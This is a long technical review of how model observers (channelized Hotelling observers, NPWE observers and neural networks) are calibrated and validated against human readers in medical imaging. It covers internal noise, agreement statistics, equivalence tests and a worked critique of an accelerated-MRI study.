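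Scanning time often limits how many images can be collected. Racine and colleagues tested 68 CT scanners, with only 40 images containing a given lesion and 90 lesion-free images for each scanner and phantom size (a phantom is an artificial stand-in for a patient). They replaced the measured signal with a theoretical 5 mm blob, so less of the template had to be estimated from the images. They still used the same 90 lesion-free images to estimate the covariance and to test the observer, so their AUCs may be slightly too high. The median AUC fell from 0.96 in the smallest phantom to 0.83 in the largest. They did not further adjust the observer to match human performance, so these values can be used to compare scanners but do not estimate how often a radiologist would find the lesion.

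### Adding random error

Even with channels, a CHO usually outperforms people at simple detection tasks. Researchers lower its performance to the human level by adding a random number, called internal noise, to its score or channel outputs. The noise also imitates the inconsistency of human readers.

Suppose the scores have a variance of σ² because the images vary, and the designer adds internal noise to each score with a variance of βσ². The average difference between the two classes does not change, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + β). Setting the result equal to human performance gives

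human d′ = model d′ / √(1 + β), or β = (model d′ / human d′)² − 1.

If the model has a d′ of 2.5 and readers have a d′ of 1.8, then β = (2.5/1.8)² − 1 ≈ 0.93. The designer has to add noise with 0.93 times the existing variance of the model's score.

If β stays the same in every condition, all of the model's d′ values shrink by the same factor. Suppose the model's d′ is 2.5 with reconstruction software A and 3.0 with software B, while the readers' is 1.8 with A and 1.5 with B. Calibrating on A divides both of the model's values by 1.39, giving 1.8 and 2.16. The model now matches the readers on A but still ranks B above A, so a hospital that followed it would buy the software with which readers perform worse.

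The match on A is not evidence that the model resembles a person, because any observer that starts with a d′ above 1.8 will match the readers on A once the designer adds enough noise, whatever image features it uses. The calibrated model's predictions can be tested only on conditions that were not used to choose the noise.

Poludniowski and colleagues set β to 3, which halves every d′. They chose this value to match five readers, four physicists and a radiologist, who had looked for features of three sizes at two levels of noise suppression. They then compared the calibrated model with the same data. Its average agreement with the readers is little evidence for the model, since the researchers had adjusted β to produce it. But the agreement across sizes and noise suppression levels is some evidence, because adjusting one number cannot make a model fit six separate results.

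Viry and colleagues calibrated the CHO's noise with human data from an earlier study, and so avoided reusing their own results. This relies on another assumption, that the same amount of noise would make the CHO match the earlier readers on the new scanners.

Some designers keep the noise fixed instead of scaling it with the variance of the score. Lee and colleagues used the same standard deviation for all six tasks, choosing the value that brought the model closest to the ten people overall. Fixed noise lowers d′ by a larger percentage on hard tasks than on easy ones. With a Hotelling-type template, the difference between the classes' mean scores and the variance of the score both equal d′², so adding internal noise with standard deviation p lowers d′ to d′²/√(d′² + p²). When p is 1, a d′ of 3 falls by 5%, to 2.85, but a d′ of 1 falls by 29%, to 0.71.

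The new value still rises whenever the old one does, so fixed noise of this kind cannot reorder the tasks, apart from sampling error. Lee and colleagues found that one of their filters, which blurs the image between slices to prevent artefacts, made people worse at finding the mass, and that the calibrated CHO predicted this loss. Because the noise could not have changed the order, that prediction is due to the channels. The contrast-to-noise ratio and other traditional measures did not correlate with detection in the same images.

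### Where to add it

Noise added to the channel outputs has a different effect from noise added to the final score. If the two pixels in the earlier example are treated as channels with a correlation of 0.6, the Hotelling observer's d′² is 56% higher than that of an observer that ignores the correlation. Proportional noise on the score divides both values by the same amount, so the advantage remains 56%. If the designer adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each channel and recalculates the template, the advantage falls to about 10%, because the channels now share a smaller part of their noise and one is less useful for correcting the other. Channel noise therefore weakens the observer's ability to use correlations, which people seem to lack, and it can change how an observer ranks images.

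*Evaluation of internal noise methods for Hotelling observer models* (2007) compared these options on real coronary angiograms, X-ray images of the heart's arteries. People and model observers had to pick which of four images contained a simulated signal. The investigators tested a CHO, a Hotelling observer applied to a square window of the image, and another that used Laguerre-Gauss channels, the smooth filters that approximate the full Hotelling observer. They added noise either to the individual channels or to the final score. The amount added to the score was constant, depended on the score's spread, or depended on its size in each trial.

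The CHO predicted human performance best with noise added to its channels, while the other two observers did so with noise added to the final score. A noise method that works for one observer therefore may not suit another. A method chosen from several because it best fit the human results would also probably fit a little less well on a new task.

Sometimes no constant β works, wherever it is placed on the score. In *On anthropomorphic decision making in a model observer*, Avanaki, Espig and colleagues (2015) studied the detection of small lesions in simulated breast tomosynthesis as the background became more cluttered. They had already built several observers that imitated the eye's sensitivity to contrast and its response to masking. The largest drop in d′ among these observers was from 2.66 in the simplest background to 1.99 in the most complex. Across the same backgrounds, one person's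 d′ fell from 3.11 to 0.64 and another's from 2.05 to 0.38.

Adding noise cannot match the model to the first person in the simple background, because that person performed better than the model. Matching the second person requires a β of about 0.7 in the simple background and about 26 in the complex one. If the model were calibrated on the simple background, it would predict a d′ of 1.53 in the complex one, four times what that person achieved.

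Avanaki and colleagues examined the errors and found that, in complex backgrounds, people mostly missed real lesions and seldom reported false ones. People seemed to want several clues at once. The new observer therefore checks whether the spot is brighter than its surroundings, than the same place in the previous slice, and than the same place in the next slice. It ranks the images on each clue and keeps the lowest of each image's three ranks, so one weak clue is enough to give an image a low rank. The researchers also made the noise in these clues grow with the clutter, which they estimated from the differences between neighbouring slices.

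The new observer better predicted the steep fall in human performance. But only two people took part, each with 35 cases per condition, and the same errors had guided the observer's design. Noise that increases with clutter will produce a steeper fall almost by definition, so the idea needs to be tested on new readers and backgrounds.

### Learning from the truth or from people

A neural network can learn from labeled examples which features of an image to use. What it learns depends on whether the labels record the truth about each image or the answer a person gave.

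Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, explain why training on the truth leads towards the ideal observer. Consider all the cases that could produce one particular image, and let q be the fraction of them that contain a lesion. If the network gives the image a probability p of containing a lesion, its average loss under the usual training rule is

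−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The output of a network with enough capacity and data will therefore approach the true probability of a lesion given the image. That probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so the network ranks images as the ideal observer does. Where people fall short of the ideal, better training makes the network perform less like them.

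The same mathematics applies if the labels are people's answers, but q is then the fraction of the time a reader would answer "present". Suppose 90% of the cases that produce a certain faint pattern contain a lesion, but readers report one only 30% of the time. A network trained on the truth will approach 0.9 for that pattern, and one trained on the readers' answers will approach 0.3.

However, averaging over many answers also removes the reader's inconsistency. If a reader forms a score from the image, adds random error to it, and answers "present" when the result is high enough, then images with higher scores before the error will get "present" more often. A network that learns this frequency will therefore rank images by the error-free score. For example, if the reader has a d′ of 1.8 and internal noise with 0.93 times the variance of the underlying score, a network trained on enough of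 that reader's answers would reach a d′ of 2.5. The network would overlook the same information as the reader but lack the random variation in the reader's answers, so the designer would still have to add noise or draw each answer at random with the learned probability.

Training on people's answers also requires many of them. Kim and colleagues avoided this need by tuning their NPWE observer to match people, then using it to label the training images. A single network trained this way predicted human performance across different types of noise better than the NPWE observer did. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, kept the true labels but trained only on kinds of signal that a human reader had identified every time.

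Another option is to train on the truth and add internal noise afterwards. Investigators tested this method on chest CT scans. Four radiologists, two of them still in specialist training, searched the scans for artificial lung nodules under 12 conditions, which differed in dose, nodule size and type, and reconstruction software. The model observer used a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and a statistical method learned to turn the network's outputs into a nodule score. The investigators then added internal noise whose standard deviation was 1.8 times that of the score. They chose this level to match the readers' average in one condition and kept it for the other 11.

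Across all 12 conditions, the correlation between the model's performance and the readers' average was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.99), and the average difference was 0.57%. The noise was calibrated in only one condition, so this is much better evidence than a match in that condition alone. However, a high correlation is easier to obtain when some conditions are far harder than others, and the readers differed from one another by 7 to 26 percentage points within a condition. The model also had fewer chances to raise a false alarm, because it searched a slab 3 mm thick while the readers searched the whole volume.

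In a test with artificial liver lesions in a CT phantom, networks learned directly from confidence ratings that people had given in a reader study. The investigators trained the networks on images from one type of reconstruction software and tested them on images from another. With a separate network for each lesion size, the correlation with human performance was 0.979 and the average error was 1.2%, compared with 0.945 and 2.2% for a CHO with internal noise. A single network for all sizes did slightly worse than the CHO, at 0.918 and 3.0%. The confidence intervals for the correlations overlapped widely, so the test does not establish which method is better, but it suggests that a network's advantage may depend on training it for a narrow task.

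In *Deep learning-based model observers that replicate human observers for PET imaging*, Fan, Ahn and colleagues (2020) found that a trained network agreed more closely with people than either the NPW observer or a CHO did. PET, or positron emission tomography, is another form of nuclear scan.

Networks may be most useful when the reader has to search. In simulated breast images, a CHO and a network had similar accuracy when the signal's location was known. *New paper by Aditya shows why CNN model observers can be better*, a summary from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the network predicted radiologists' performance better than linear observers did when they had to search. The network did not predict how much trouble people have finding small targets in a three-dimensional stack of images. This is likely because people see fine detail only near where they are looking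 and cannot look everywhere in a large stack, while a network examines every part equally closely.

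## What evidence shows that a machine observer matches human readers?

Designers who tune or train an observer to behave like people must then test it against readers on images they did not use for tuning or training. The observer can agree with readers in several ways. It may rank imaging conditions in the same order, its scores may correlate with theirs, or its performance may fall within a set distance of theirs. It may also measure the same difference between two imaging systems, or give the same answer for each image. An observer can agree with readers in one of these ways but not another, and each kind of agreement supports different uses of the observer.

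### Ranking and correlation

An engineer can use a machine observer to choose the best setting if it ranks conditions as human readers do. But a correct ranking of only two conditions is weak evidence that it does, because guessing would succeed half the time, compared with once in 24 tries for four conditions. Some rankings are also too easy to predict to be good evidence. Almost any observer does better at a higher radiation dose, however little it resembles a person. A correct ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are, so the observer may predict a big improvement where readers gain almost nothing.

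Correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when readers' scores are plotted against the observer's, regardless of the line's position or slope. Suppose readers have AUCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in three conditions, and the observer has AUCs of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The correlation is exactly 1. But if a hospital requires an AUC of at least 0.85, all three conditions pass on the observer's scores and only one passes on the readers'. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people with neural networks in *Beyond accuracy* and left out correlation because earlier work had shown that it is not a suitable measure of agreement.

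Correlation also rises with the range of difficulty in the test. Suppose the observer's AUC misses the readers' AUC by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the readers' own AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.10 across conditions, we should expect a correlation of about

0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.03²) = 0.96.

If the conditions are more alike, and the readers' AUCs have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.55, even though the observer's errors are equally large in both tests. An investigator can therefore raise the correlation by including some very easy and some very hard conditions, even if the observer will be used to compare two scanners that are almost equally good.

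### Levels and differences

A stricter test is whether the observer's performance in each condition lies within a margin of the readers'. Before the test, the investigators set this margin as the largest gap they will accept. An observer that passes can be used to estimate how often readers will succeed in those conditions.

A machine observer that scores within a set margin of human readers on each system can still rank the systems in the wrong order. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and readers score 0.86 on system A and 0.90 on system B, while the observer scores 0.90 on A and 0.87 on B. The observer is within the margin on both systems but ranks them in the wrong order. Errors in opposite directions add up, so the observer can misjudge the difference between two systems by up to twice the margin.

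An observer can also fail this test but still predict the difference between two systems perfectly, for example if it beats readers by 0.08 on both. Since engineers mostly use model observers to compare systems, the more relevant test is often whether the observer's gain from one system to the other is close to the readers' gain.

Investigators also need to choose the scale for that subtraction in advance, because two observers with equal gains on one scale can have quite different gains on another. For example, an increase in AUC from 0.80 to 0.84 adds about 0.22 to d′, but an increase from 0.94 to 0.98 adds about 0.71.

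### The same answers image by image

Observers with identical scores may make mistakes on different images. Suppose a machine and a reader each choose correctly on 80% of 2AFC trials, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Each trial has only two images, so they also pick the same image when both are wrong, and their answers match on 68% of trials. Agreement of 68% would therefore show no similarity beyond their equal accuracy.

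Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the machine and the reader agree on 84% of trials, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that two equally accurate observers would have this κ if one copied half of the other's answers and answered the rest independently.

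Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare people with 16 neural networks trained to recognize objects in photographs. The test images included line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were hard, and the networks agreed among themselves even more. But kappa between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. The networks date from 2020 or earlier and were not built to predict readers, but the result shows that agreement among several machine observers is not evidence that any of them agrees with people.

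Kappa cannot reach 1 when the machine and the reader differ in accuracy. If the machine is right on 95% of trials and the reader on 80%, they can agree on at most 85%. Chance alone would produce 77% agreement, so kappa cannot exceed 0.35, even if all the machine's errors fall on images that the reader also got wrong. Kappa estimates are also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalysed earlier comparisons, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between networks did not.

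Internal noise makes a machine observer fail on random images, which may not be the ones readers get wrong, so image-by-image agreement becomes harder to reach. Readers are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to agree with a reader more often than another reader would.

Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, describe a test called interchangeability for deciding whether a new type of scan can replace a current one. Investigators first measure how often readers agree with one another when they all use the current method, then how often results from the new method agree with results from the current one. The same logic applies to replacing a reader with a machine. If readers agree with one another on 84% of cases, a machine that agrees with them on 83% adds very little disagreement, while one that agrees with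 them on only 70% adds a lot. Investigators have to define agreement and set the largest acceptable drop before they begin.

A low kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the readers are. Omoumi and Obuchowski discuss a study of a shortened spine MRI protocol in which kappa between the old and new protocols was as low as 0.39 for some findings. The study did not report how consistent each reader was, so the low value may reflect inconsistent readers rather than a worse protocol.

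Interchangeability does not require ground truth, so it is useful when patients have no biopsy or surgery to settle the diagnosis, but it cannot show that the answers are correct. Some investigators treat the current method's findings as the truth and calculate the new method's accuracy against them. Omoumi and Obuchowski point out that the two methods often make similar errors, which this approach counts as correct answers.

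A hospital that wanted a machine to read individual patients' scans would need this kind of evidence, but an engineer who wants to know how a lower dose affects average performance would not.

### Readers and cases are both samples

All these comparisons depend on which readers took part. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, 11 readers worked in changing pairs on 83,265 sets of mammograms. The share of women recalled for further tests ranged from 1.4% to 7.9% across pairs. Some of that spread is chance, since certain pairs read only a hundred or so cases, but a study that recruited a few of these readers could get quite different results depending on which ones it chose. Results also depend on the sample of images, since another set might be easier or harder.

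Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis counts both sources of uncertainty. Its purpose, as Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, explains, is to estimate an average performance that should hold for the wider populations of readers and cases. If every reader reads every case, the variance of the average proportion correct is

variance = R/N_R + C/N_C + E/(N_R × N_C),

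where N_R and N_C are the numbers of readers and cases. R is the variance in skill between readers, and C is the variance in difficulty between cases. E covers everything else, including images that only certain readers find hard.

More cases reduce the second and third terms but not the first. Suppose the readers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. With four readers, the standard error of their average is at least 0.05/√4 = 0.025, however many cases they read. If each of the four read 500 cases and scored 80%, an analyst who treated the 2,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.009, which is far too small.

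Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show that the number of readers can greatly affect how many patients a study needs. Using data from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI display, they calculated what a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. A study with six readers would need 170 patients, and one with five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

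An analyst can instead treat the readers as fixed, which requires fewer cases, but the conclusion then covers only those particular readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any study that aims to generalize to other readers. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with disease, and 25 to 100 without.

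A model observer with a fixed template adds no variation between readers, but its score still depends on the test images. If the designers retrain it for each new use, its score also depends on the training images.

### Showing that a difference is small

In the aorta study, the average AUC was 0.941 with one display and 0.897 with the other. The difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0517), but its 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 0.088. Because the data were compatible with either no difference or a large one, they could not show that the displays were equivalent.

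Small studies produce wide confidence intervals, so if "not significant" counted as proof of equality, investigators could obtain that proof by recruiting fewer readers. Yet Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers make this mistake, misreporting non-significant results as showing no effect. May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018), in *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call it a pervasive fallacy in abstracts on children's radiology.

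An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the margin unless the data rule that out. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe the usual method, two one-sided tests, in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. For a model observer, one test has to reject the possibility that it outperforms readers by the margin or more, and the other that it underperforms them by the margin or more. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. An observer can therefore pass even if its difference from readers is statistically significant. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03 and the margin is 0.05, the observer differs from readers, but by less than the investigators decided would matter.

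A non-inferiority test checks only that the new method is not worse by more than the margin. That is enough for a diagnostic product, where finding more cancers than a radiologist is an improvement. An observer meant to predict radiologists' performance needs an equivalence test, which checks the difference in both directions, because a score far above theirs is as misleading as one far below. *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* adapts the standard MRMC calculations to both kinds of test.

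No formula supplies the margin. Tomek and colleagues advise investigators to identify the smallest difference that would change a decision and to justify their answer openly. Two breast-screening studies give a sense of the usual margins in radiology. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human first readers and allowed a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity and in specificity. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* allowed a loss of 0.05 in AUC when an AI system sorted out the normal exams beforehand. For a model observer that will compare two imaging systems, the margin should be small relative to the difference between them.

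### A learned observer for accelerated MRI

A 2026 study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows this procedure from start to finish and includes enough detail for others to check the result. Yu and colleagues wanted to know how much fine detail survives when an MRI scanner saves time by collecting only part of the usual data. They simulated scans 4.9 and 16.4 times faster than normal, which kept about 21% and 6% of the data. They made one set of images from these data with a conventional method, and a second set by cleaning up the first with a neural network.

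The task was to tell a short line from a pair of neighbouring dots, both slightly blurred. At poor resolution, the two dots merge and look like a line. Such shapes are rare in real brains, so the investigators inserted them into the white matter of synthetic brain images made by a generative model trained on real scans.

The observer was a network with eight convolutional layers. The investigators were concerned that a network trained on every kind of signal would learn to use differences too faint for people to see, so they used a reader's performance to choose the training signals. A trained non-physician reader took a series of 2AFC tests, each with 50 pairs of conventional images at one signal brightness, length and acceleration. A kind of signal entered the training set for that acceleration only if the reader got all 50 pairs right. The investigators trained a base network on fully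 sampled scans, then refined a separate copy for each combination of acceleration and reconstruction method.

This selection is less exact than it sounds, because a reader with a true accuracy of 94% would get 50 out of 50 about one time in 20, and only one reader took the tests. A network trained on easy signals could also still do better than people on harder ones, so the investigators had to compare it with readers directly.

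The investigators began with a pilot study in which three readers each judged the same 50 pairs. The readers averaged 0.93 correct, and an early version of the observer scored 0.88. The investigators had set the margin at 0.1, so the gap of 0.053 left 0.047 for sampling error. They planned four comparisons and divided the 5% significance level by four to limit the chance of passing by luck. At that level, the confidence interval extends 2.5 standard errors on each side, so the standard error had to be below 0.047/2.5, or about 0.019, and they aimed for 0.0155.

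Four readers and 640 pairs of images were enough to meet this target. To save time, only one reader judged each pair, so each reader judged 160 pairs in each of the four conditions. With N_R readers and N_C pairs, the variance of the readers' average in this design is R/N_R + (C + E)/N_C. The published pilot results imply that R was about 0.0001 and C + E about 0.062, so the readers' variance would be 0.0001/4 + 0.062/640 ≈ 0.00012. Adding a similar variance for the observer gives about 0.00024, and the square root of that is the target of 0.0155.

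The plan depended heavily on the very small value of R, which came from only three people. That value implies a standard deviation of about 0.01 among readers' true scores. If the standard deviation were actually 0.05, four readers could not have met the target with any number of images. All four readers in the main study were trained non-physicians, so the results extend to similar people but not necessarily to radiologists. However, telling a line from two dots requires little medical knowledge.

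The main study gave these proportions correct, with the published confidence intervals for the difference:

| Acceleration | Reconstruction | Readers | Observer | Observer minus readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | Conventional | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.043 (−0.008 to 0.095) |
| 4.9 | AI | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.029 (−0.008 to 0.066) |
| 16.4 | Conventional | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.065 (0.034 to 0.095) |
| 16.4 | AI | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.003 (−0.019 to 0.024) |

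All four intervals lie inside the margin of 0.1, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the observer was statistically similar to the readers. (The two accelerations are not directly comparable, because the signals were almost twice as bright at 16.4 to keep the task from becoming too hard.)

The paper labels its intervals 95%, although the plan called for wider, corrected ones. If the label is right, widening the intervals to the planned level would move the upper limits for the conventional images to about 0.109 and 0.104, just outside the margin. If the intervals already include the correction, all four comparisons pass as planned. In either case, the overall claim that the observer passes in every condition holds at the ordinary 5% level. That claim does not need the correction, because it would be wrong only if the observer were outside the margin in at least one condition and still passed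 there, and each test limits the chance of that to 5%.

### The difference the margin missed

The same results are much less reassuring as a comparison of the two reconstruction methods. At an acceleration of 16.4, readers improved by 0.07, from 0.89 on the conventional images to 0.96 on the AI images, while the observer improved by only 0.01, from 0.95 to 0.96. The observer passed the test in both conditions but showed little of the difference that readers showed between them. At an acceleration of 4.9, it matched the readers much more closely, with a gain of 0.03 against their 0.04.

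The readers' gain at 16.4 was about 0.062 larger than the observer's, based on the unrounded differences, and sampling error is unlikely to explain this gap. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.025 to 0.10 for the gap. The true interval is probably narrower because the same readers judged corresponding images in both conditions.

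The observer's high scores left it less room to improve, but this does not explain all of the gap between its gain and the readers'. On the shorter signals, 5 and 6 mm long, the readers' scores rose from 0.83 to 0.93 and the observer's from 0.91 to 0.94. After conversion to d′, which does not flatten out near the top, the readers gained about 0.74 and the observer about 0.30.

More likely, the observer was closer to the ideal than the readers were, so it had less to gain from denoising. It outscored them in all four conditions, even though its training was designed to keep it at their level and it had scored below them in a pilot.

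Yu and colleagues give two reasons for choosing what they call a relatively relaxed margin. First, the study was a proof of concept, meant to produce an observer whose performance follows the same trends as readers' rather than to establish that two reconstruction methods are equivalent. Second, they note that readers vary widely, citing a breast-imaging study in which individual AUCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.905.

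Neither reason fits the test very well. Variation among readers is a good reason not to expect an observer to match every individual, but the test compared it with the readers' average, and the pilot readers hardly differed. If the aim is to follow trends, it is more natural to test the change from one condition to another. The margin of 0.1 was larger than either change the readers showed. With a margin of 0.05, as in the breast-screening studies, the observer would have passed in only one condition, the AI images at 16.4.

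No two readers in the main study judged the same pair, so the study cannot show how often readers agree with one another, which an interchangeability test would require. Yu and colleagues also report no image-by-image comparison between the observer and the readers.

The gap in gains affects the study's other main finding, that similarity scores and task performance were inconsistent at 16.4-fold acceleration. Yu and colleagues measured how closely each fast scan resembled a fully sampled one, using SSIM and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score based on the average squared error. At this acceleration, the AI method raised PSNR from 26.6 to 33.5 decibels, a nearly fivefold reduction in squared error, and raised SSIM from 0.59 to 0.81. But at most signal lengths, the observer performed about the same or slightly worse with the AI images than with the conventional ones.

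But the readers did better with the AI images, as PSNR and SSIM would suggest. The claim of inconsistency therefore depends on the observer's result in the one comparison where it clearly differed from the readers' results.

Similarity scores can mislead, as the denoised heart scans suggested. *Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (Jha, Myers and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case with PET scans. In the MRI study, the stronger evidence against these scores comes from comparing the AI images with full scans. The AI images had almost the same PSNR at the two accelerations (33.9 and 33.5 decibels), but the observer's AUC was lower on them than on full scans. For signals 4 mm long, it was lower by about 25% at an acceleration of 4.9 and 40% at 16.4. For 5 mm signals, it was lower by 5% and 10%. The readers have not confirmed the size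 of these losses, because they saw no full scans and no 4 mm signals. One published example does not depend on the observer. At 16.4, the AI method turned a line into what looks like two dots, but its image still had a higher PSNR and SSIM than the conventional image, which showed the line correctly.

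## How well have model observers predicted readers, and where have they failed?

Model observers have predicted readers best on simple detection tasks in which the reader knows exactly where a lesion would be. Most published comparisons use such tasks. Many use CT scans of a phantom, because investigators can put artificial lesions of known size in it and scan it hundreds of times without harming anyone.

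### Lesions in a known place

In *Correlation between a 2D channelized Hotelling observer and human observers* (2017), Yu, Chen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic scanned a phantom containing 18 faint spheres, in six sizes and three contrasts. They scanned it 100 times at each of five radiation doses, the highest about 16 times the lowest. From these scans they built 16 two-alternative tests of 100 trials each, which differed in dose, lesion and reconstruction software. Three medical physicists took every test twice, once with single slices and once with a small stack of slices that they could page through, as radiologists do.

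A single-slice CHO correlated at 0.972 with the physicists' single-slice scores, and a multi-slice version correlated at 0.952 with their scores on the stacks. The simpler single-slice CHO predicted the stack scores just as well, with a correlation of 0.957 (95% confidence interval 0.879 to 0.985). The investigators had already validated the single-slice CHO, so this was partly a test of an existing observer in a new viewing mode.

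These correlations could hardly be much higher, because some of the scatter is chance. A reader who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points on a test of 100 trials. But the correlations are also high partly because the tests covered a wide range of difficulty. Even at a correlation of 0.957, the scatter around the best-fitting line is √(1 − 0.957²), or 29%, of the spread in the readers' scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the 16 tests, predictions from the line would typically be off by about 0.035. An engineer could accept that error when comparing very different doses, but perhaps not when comparing two similar protocols.

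In *Correlation between human detection accuracy and observer model-based image quality metrics*, Solomon and Samei (2016) used more readers and compared several model observers with simpler measures. Eleven readers took two-alternative tests on CT images of a phantom with lesions in five contrasts and three sizes. The study used two kinds of software to reconstruct the images. The results below give the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree.

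| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio, weighted by lesion area | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| NPW | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| NPW with internal noise | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| NPWE | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| NPWE with internal noise | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| CHO | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CHO with internal noise | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The plain contrast-to-noise ratio failed badly, as expected from Rose's argument about lesion size. Weighting it by the lesion's area made it predict readers almost as well as the model observers did. The eye filter, channels and internal noise together added at most 0.05 to the Pearson correlation. On a phantom with lesions of several sizes, a correlation of about 0.85 is therefore evidence that a measure takes account of size, but only weak evidence that it works like a person's visual system. The agreement can't be due to tuning the noise, because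 observers without internal noise did nearly as well as those with it.

Tuning played a larger part in a study of breast cone-beam CT, which makes three-dimensional images of the breast. In *Human and model observer performance for lesion detection*, Han, Kim and Baek (2018) asked seven people to pick which of four images contained a 2 mm lesion. The images came from six versions of the reconstruction, each viewed in two planes. The researchers then adjusted one parameter of each model observer so that its percentage correct matched the seven people's as closely as possible. They adjusted only one because fitting more would risk matching quirks of the data.

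An NPWE observer whose eye filter peaked at 7 cycles per degree matched the readers best. A version with added internal noise and the filter peak fixed at about 4 cycles per degree, where the human eye is most sensitive, matched them less closely. The investigators did not test the best setting on new images, so it may not suit another scanner or lesion.

The reader data also contradicted a shortcut earlier researchers had used, which took a shallower slope in the image's power spectrum to mean easier detection. The reconstruction on which people did best had a steeper slope than the one on which they did worst. The shortcut came from mammography and did not account for the filters and X-ray noise in CT.

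Smaller studies have reported even better agreement. In *Patient Exposure Optimisation Through Task-Based Assessment of a New Model-Based Iterative Reconstruction*, Ott, Ba and colleagues (2016) compared a CHO with three readers on a phantom scanned at four doses. They found strong agreement and suggested that hospitals could lower the dose further. In *Correlation between model observer and human observer performance*, three readers looked for faint 3 mm and 5 mm lesions without knowing where they were. For both sizes, the CHO ranked four doses in the same order as the readers did. This perfect rank correlation is less impressive because almost any observer does better at a higher dose. But the AUC values also agreed well, so a CHO can predict readers on at least some tasks with an uncertain location.

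### Searching a stack of slices

The best-documented failure is in searching three-dimensional images. In *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images*, Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2020) hid one of two signals in stacks of 100 slices of computer-generated noise. The small signal was a sharp-edged sphere spanning 0.13 degrees of visual angle, meant to resemble a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can indicate breast cancer. The large one was a soft blob spanning about 0.55 degrees, more like a mass.

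In the first experiment, six undergraduates scrolled through the stacks and said whether a signal was present. They did 32 percentage points better with the small signal than with the large one when a marker showed where the signal would be, but this advantage disappeared when they had to search the whole stack. A second group of seven undergraduates searched both full stacks and single slices. They did better on the stacks when looking for the large signal, which the stacks contain more information about, but significantly worse when looking for the small one.

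The investigators ran an ideal observer, an NPWE observer and three versions of the CHO on the same tasks. Each observer calculated a score at every location in the image. They also built a new observer, the foveated search model, which processes fine detail only near its point of fixation. The table compares the results.

| | Marked location, 3D | Search, 3D | Small signal, 3D search compared with 2D | Large signal, 3D search compared with 2D |
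|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Small signal easier | No clear difference | Worse | Better |
| Ideal observer and CHOs | Small signal easier | Small signal easier | Better | Better |
| NPWE | Large signal easier | Large signal easier | Better | Better |
| Foveated search model | Small signal easier | Large signal easier | Worse | Better |

All the standard model observers predicted that the stacks would help with both signals, because in these models the added evidence from the extra slices outweighs the larger number of places to check. An engineer who relied on these models to decide whether to replace single images with stacks would have expected stacks to improve detection of microcalcifications, but readers would have missed more of them.

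Readers did worse on the small signal in 3D search than in 2D search. That result is firmer than a reversal, in which the small signal is easier than the large one at a marked location but harder in search. The data from the first experiment don't quite support a reversal, because readers' scores for the two signals in 3D search did not differ significantly (p = 0.34). The foveated model predicted a larger gap between the signals than the readers showed. The investigators think the model was better than people at combining evidence about the large signal across slices.

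### Why known locations hid the problem

People see fine detail only with the fovea, the small central part of the retina. When the possible location of a lesion is marked, a reader looks straight at it, so the task depends entirely on central vision. Standard model observers describe only central vision and apply it to the whole image at once, which does no harm when there is only one place to look.

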